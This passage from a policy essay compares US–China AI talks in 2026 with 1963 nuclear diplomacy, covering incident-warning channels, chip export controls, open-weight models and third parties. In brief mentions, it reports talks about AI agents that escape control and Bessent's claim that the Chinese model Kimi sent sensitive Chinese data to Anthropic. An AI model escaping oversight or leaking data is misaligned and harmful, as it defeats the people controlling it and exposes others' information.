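The next day Bessent went further, telling CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that nobody should launch a major operation without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither Xinhua account includes this, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how it would work. Bessent may well be right, since Joe Biden and Xi made a similar point about nuclear weapons in November 2024. But without a published text, outsiders cannot tell what China promised.

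| Date in 2026 | Subject | Who has stated it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 May | Keeping powerful models from non-state "bad actors" | Bessent, in an interview |
| 25–26 September | A dialogue on AI's risks and benefits | Both governments, in writing |
| 25–26 September | A channel for AI incidents | Both governments, in writing |
| 19 November | Keeping AI under human control | Xi, in the Chinese account |
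| 20 November | Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent, in an interview |

### Third parties in the talks

The September texts on AI do not mention any other state, company or group, but Bessent has spoken about non-state actors. In May he said that the two governments would set up a protocol to keep them from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). In October he said that the talks had covered AI agents that escape control and non-state groups that use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). Chinese officials have been vaguer. After the New York meeting, Xinhua reported only a discussion of issues "relating to AI."

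Through the incident channel Bessent describes, each government would warn the other about its own models. This resembles the 1971 agreement on accidental missile launches. Washington signed that agreement a year after refusing joint action against a third nuclear power, so rivals can agree to exchange warnings without agreeing on what to do about anyone else.

In September the two governments did agree on a limit for another country, though on nuclear weapons rather than AI. Both said that Iran should keep its promise not to develop them, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). Neither gave up much by saying so, since Iran says it does not want a bomb. They still disagreed about using force to uphold the limit, as China had condemned the American attacks on Iran's nuclear sites.

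### Do they fear the same thing?

Bessent has said the "biggest risk" for the United States on AI is China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). Trump has resisted calls to slow AI down because he thinks China would catch up. After Shenzhen, Bessent called the American lead the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks.

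China's spy chief warned in September that AI could be used for "cognitive" warfare against the government, and Brown describes a wider worry in Beijing that AI could weaken the Communist Party's control over information. Washington does not share this fear, so a chatbot that will discuss the Tiananmen killings of 1989 is a security problem only for Beijing.

Both governments have reason to fear runaway agents and criminals with powerful models. Bessent told Axios that the Chinese had not realized how strong their open models were. He said they changed their minds partly because Kimi, a Chinese model, had sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. This is an American official's reading of Chinese thinking, and he had an interest in showing that his talks were working.

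Khrushchev told Harriman that a Chinese bomb did not concern him, but Xi says publicly that AI carries risks, so an American envoy today would have something to discuss. The harder problem is that each government worries more about the other than about any third party. Washington fears losing its lead, and Beijing fears American efforts to hold it back. Kennedy and Khrushchev also had different fears in 1963, but the nuclear programs they feared most belonged to third countries.

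### What each side might ask for

According to *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, Beijing wanted in May to head off new tariffs and export controls and to get Washington to "manage" Taiwan's behavior. Beijing would probably bring up chips and Taiwan if Washington asked for help with an AI limit, as Dobrynin brought up the Multilateral Force in May 1963.

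Washington has so far kept chip export controls separate from its AI proposals to Beijing. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent's September proposal left out the controls. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened them again, with rules that covered chips in overseas data centers where Chinese customers rent computing power. The best American chip China can buy under license is Nvidia's second-tier H200. Bessent says China has ordered few of these because it wants to build its own chip industry, which he thinks is many years behind.

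Selling China better chips would be a more dangerous concession than dropping the Multilateral Force. Dropping the fleet gave the Soviet Union no new weapons, but the chips would give China more of the compute that a limit is supposed to restrict. Washington could not take them back if China stopped cooperating. It could instead promise not to add new controls as long as Beijing kept its side of the bargain. That promise would be easier to withdraw, but it will be worth less to Beijing as Chinese chips improve.

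Taiwan is a harder subject. According to Xinhua, Xi told Trump in Shenzhen to "do the right thing" about the island, and Trump replied that the United States does not support "Taiwan independence." American officials have said the same for decades, and neither Xinhua account connects the statement to AI. A larger concession, such as ending arms sales to Taiwan, would meet strong opposition in Congress and could endanger the island's chip factories, on which a limit on compute would depend.

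Washington would probably ask Beijing to restrain the Chinese companies that release model weights for anyone to copy. Bessent complained in October that their models were 80 to 90 percent as powerful as American ones, had no guardrails, and could be imported anywhere.

The two governments have already made a bargain of this kind over fentanyl, a synthetic drug that kills tens of thousands of Americans a year. Mexican gangs make it largely from chemicals produced in China. In late 2025, in the middle of a trade war, Trump halved a tariff he had imposed over fentanyl after Xi promised tighter controls on those chemicals. In September 2026 the White House welcomed Chinese export controls on two more of them, and both governments noted recent arrests. China was restricting its own exporters to keep supplies from criminals elsewhere, in return for a lower US tariff.

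Such cooperation can stop suddenly. After House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, Beijing suspended anti-drug cooperation with the United States for more than a year. A pause that long would matter more for AI, because the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls so quickly.

### Can each control its own side?

By 1963 Moscow had lost its hold over China. In 2026 Washington and Beijing have considerable power over their own AI companies, but neither has agreed to use it to keep models from others.

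The American government reviews new models only when companies volunteer them, though Bessent says it reserves the right to intervene if a company ignores safety concerns. When Axios asked him about executives who warn that they could lose control of their models, he said, "Well, then they should slow down." An American negotiator would have trouble asking other countries to accept a limit that American companies do not have to obey.

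The Chinese government controls its companies more tightly, and they must pass a security assessment before they offer a chatbot to the Chinese public. But it has also encouraged them to release open models. In July 2026 China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, most of them in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). If Beijing now restricted Chinese models, it would disappoint governments whose support it has been seeking.

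The companies that supply chipmakers are mostly in countries allied with the United States. The Netherlands makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, Japan makes other essential equipment and materials, and South Korea makes most of the advanced memory. After months of American persuasion, the Dutch and Japanese governments restricted sales of chipmaking equipment in 2023. These restrictions resemble the nuclear supplier controls of the 1970s, but the Soviet Union helped write those, whereas Beijing would be joining a system that its rival built mainly to slow China down.

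Beijing also has some leverage, because China produces most of the world's refined rare earths, metals that electronics makers need. China put export controls on them in 2025, and Washington was still trying to restore normal supplies in September 2026.

### Who the third parties would be

| Third party | Who has the most influence over it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| American allies, such as Britain, France and Japan | Washington, through chips and defense ties | They would want a say in the limit |
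| Other middle powers, such as India, Brazil and the Gulf states | Whichever power supplies their chips and models | They could play the two powers off against each other |
| Open-weight developers | Mostly Beijing; Washington for American ones | Nobody can recall weights after release |
| Criminal groups | The police wherever they operate | They can use models that others trained |

Allies would be the easiest to press, since even West Germany eventually signed the Nonproliferation Treaty. But the allies that supply chipmakers would have leverage to resist, because a limit on compute would fail without them. France and West Germany used similar leverage as nuclear exporters in the 1970s.

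India and the Gulf states would have more room to bargain because the rival power can make them a better offer, which is the reason Coe and Vaynman give. If Washington cut off a Gulf state's chips for breaking a limit, China could offer its own, though today's Chinese chips would be a poor substitute. For now, the United States can therefore enforce a limit on large training runs in such countries without much Chinese help, but it will need that help if China becomes a major chip exporter.

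Middle powers have shown little enthusiasm for leaving AI to two governments. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, said at Davos in January 2026 that Canada was working with other democracies to avoid having to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers" (hyperscalers are giant cloud companies). India has objected to this kind of arrangement since the 1960s, and its officials described the order under the Nonproliferation Treaty as "nuclear apartheid."

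George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, thinks other countries may follow the American and Chinese notification mechanism. That is plausible, since a warning system takes nothing away from them. But a limit set by two powers that went on building larger models would give other countries the same grievance India had.

### China's memory of being the target

Chinese leaders have spoken against AI monopolies. In October 2023 Xi launched the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles declaring that all countries should have "equal rights to develop and use AI" and opposing exclusive groups that hold others back. In July 2025 the premier, Li Qiang, warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Beijing objected on similar grounds to the test ban in 1963 and the Nonproliferation Treaty in 1968.

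Neither of Xinhua's accounts of Shenzhen mentions that China was once the target of such ideas. But Chinese officials celebrate the program that produced the country's first bombs and satellite as a triumph of self-reliance, achieved after the Soviets left. Similarly, Asia Times reports that Chinese commentators broadly agree that more American curbs on chips will only push Chinese companies to become self-sufficient.

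If China's government helped police other countries' AI, it would have to explain how this differed from the monopoly it had denounced. It has made a similar change before. After joining the Nonproliferation Treaty, which gave it a privileged position, it was willing to help enforce the rules through sanctions on Iran, but not through bombing. Its leaders may come to see AI limits the same way if they consider China's position under them fair.

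### What a leak would cost

Unlike Khrushchev, Xi has no rival like Mao who could use news of cooperation with Washington against him. The AI talks are also public, as both presidents want, so news of an ordinary conversation about third parties would do little harm.

But if a plan for sabotage or an attack became public, Xi would have to answer to the governments that accepted Chinese AI partnerships, and Trump would face critics at home. American politicians already disagree about the talks, and not along party lines, according to Semafor. Some see value in the talks but do not trust China, while others think the talks could backfire.

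A leak would also warn the target. An AI developer could then copy the model weights to another country within hours, whereas China could not have moved an enrichment plant. A plan to use force against an AI project would therefore need stricter secrecy than Kennedy's did.

Supplier controls and inspections have a large advantage here because they still work when their targets know about them. For example, a company that knows suppliers are barred from selling it chips still cannot buy them.

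### Is cooperation likelier than in 1963?

One reason to think joint enforcement is more likely now than in 1963 is that the leaders meet more often. Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026 and planned a fourth meeting for mid-December in Miami. Kennedy and Khrushchev met only once, in Vienna. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the new working groups and crisis arrangements looked like an effort to make the calmer relationship last. A commentary from Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "promising."

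Frequent talks do not always lead to much agreement. Washington and Moscow set up their first hotline in June 1963, a month before Harriman's trip, but it did not make Khrushchev more willing to discuss China. Trump's personal warmth toward Xi may not outlast his presidency, and Xi's government could lose interest in talking if the trade truce collapsed. Still, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before a crisis comes. The nuclear record supports them, since the Soviet warning about South Africa in 1977 came after years of American and Soviet work on shared controls.

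China also has fewer obligations to the likely third parties than the Soviet Union had to China. Its only formal ally is North Korea. Beijing would not have to break a treaty to let Washington stop a criminal group or cut off a company in a third country. Both governments can still withhold things, such as chips or models.

The opposing argument is that the two countries are racing each other. Bessent said on 10 November that American and Chinese interests "will not always coincide," and the dialogue he described included no commitment to slow AI down, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). At the Shenzhen summit, Trump rejected global AI regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). A country that is behind can easily take Xi's position,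 since a general slowdown would help it catch up.

The United States and the Soviet Union wrote the Nonproliferation Treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries even as they were adding long-range missiles of their own. The treaty could leave their own weapons alone because an American missile in a silo did not help anyone else build one. Discoveries by leading AI companies, however, reduce the compute that third parties need. A limit on others would therefore last only if Washington and Beijing accepted one too, and each would then have to trust the other to limit the program it fears most.

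Washington and Beijing would also have less time than the superpowers had to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. The superpowers took almost three years to get from the first American draft of the Nonproliferation Treaty to signature. If the compute an AI project needs kept falling threefold a year, the same project would need only about a twenty-fifth as many chips by the end of such a negotiation. Once rivals have a treaty, they can act faster in a single case, as they did over the Kalahari test site.

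The comparison with 1963 fails most clearly because Washington would now need China's help, as it needed the Soviet Union's then, while still trying to slow China's own program. If an American envoy asked Xi what he would do, or let the United States do, about a dangerous AI project in a third country, Xi would have to wonder whether China would be next, a worry Khrushchev did not have about a raid on Lanzhou.

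This suspicion matters least when the third parties are criminal groups. Neither government protects their right to AI, and acting against them does not change the balance between Washington and Beijing. The two countries already cooperate against drug traffickers and online fraud, and Bessent's remarks since May suggest that AI misuse by such groups is the part of the problem they have been most willing to discuss. But criminal groups will usually get their models from a state or a large company, and police work would not stop either from training a dangerous one.
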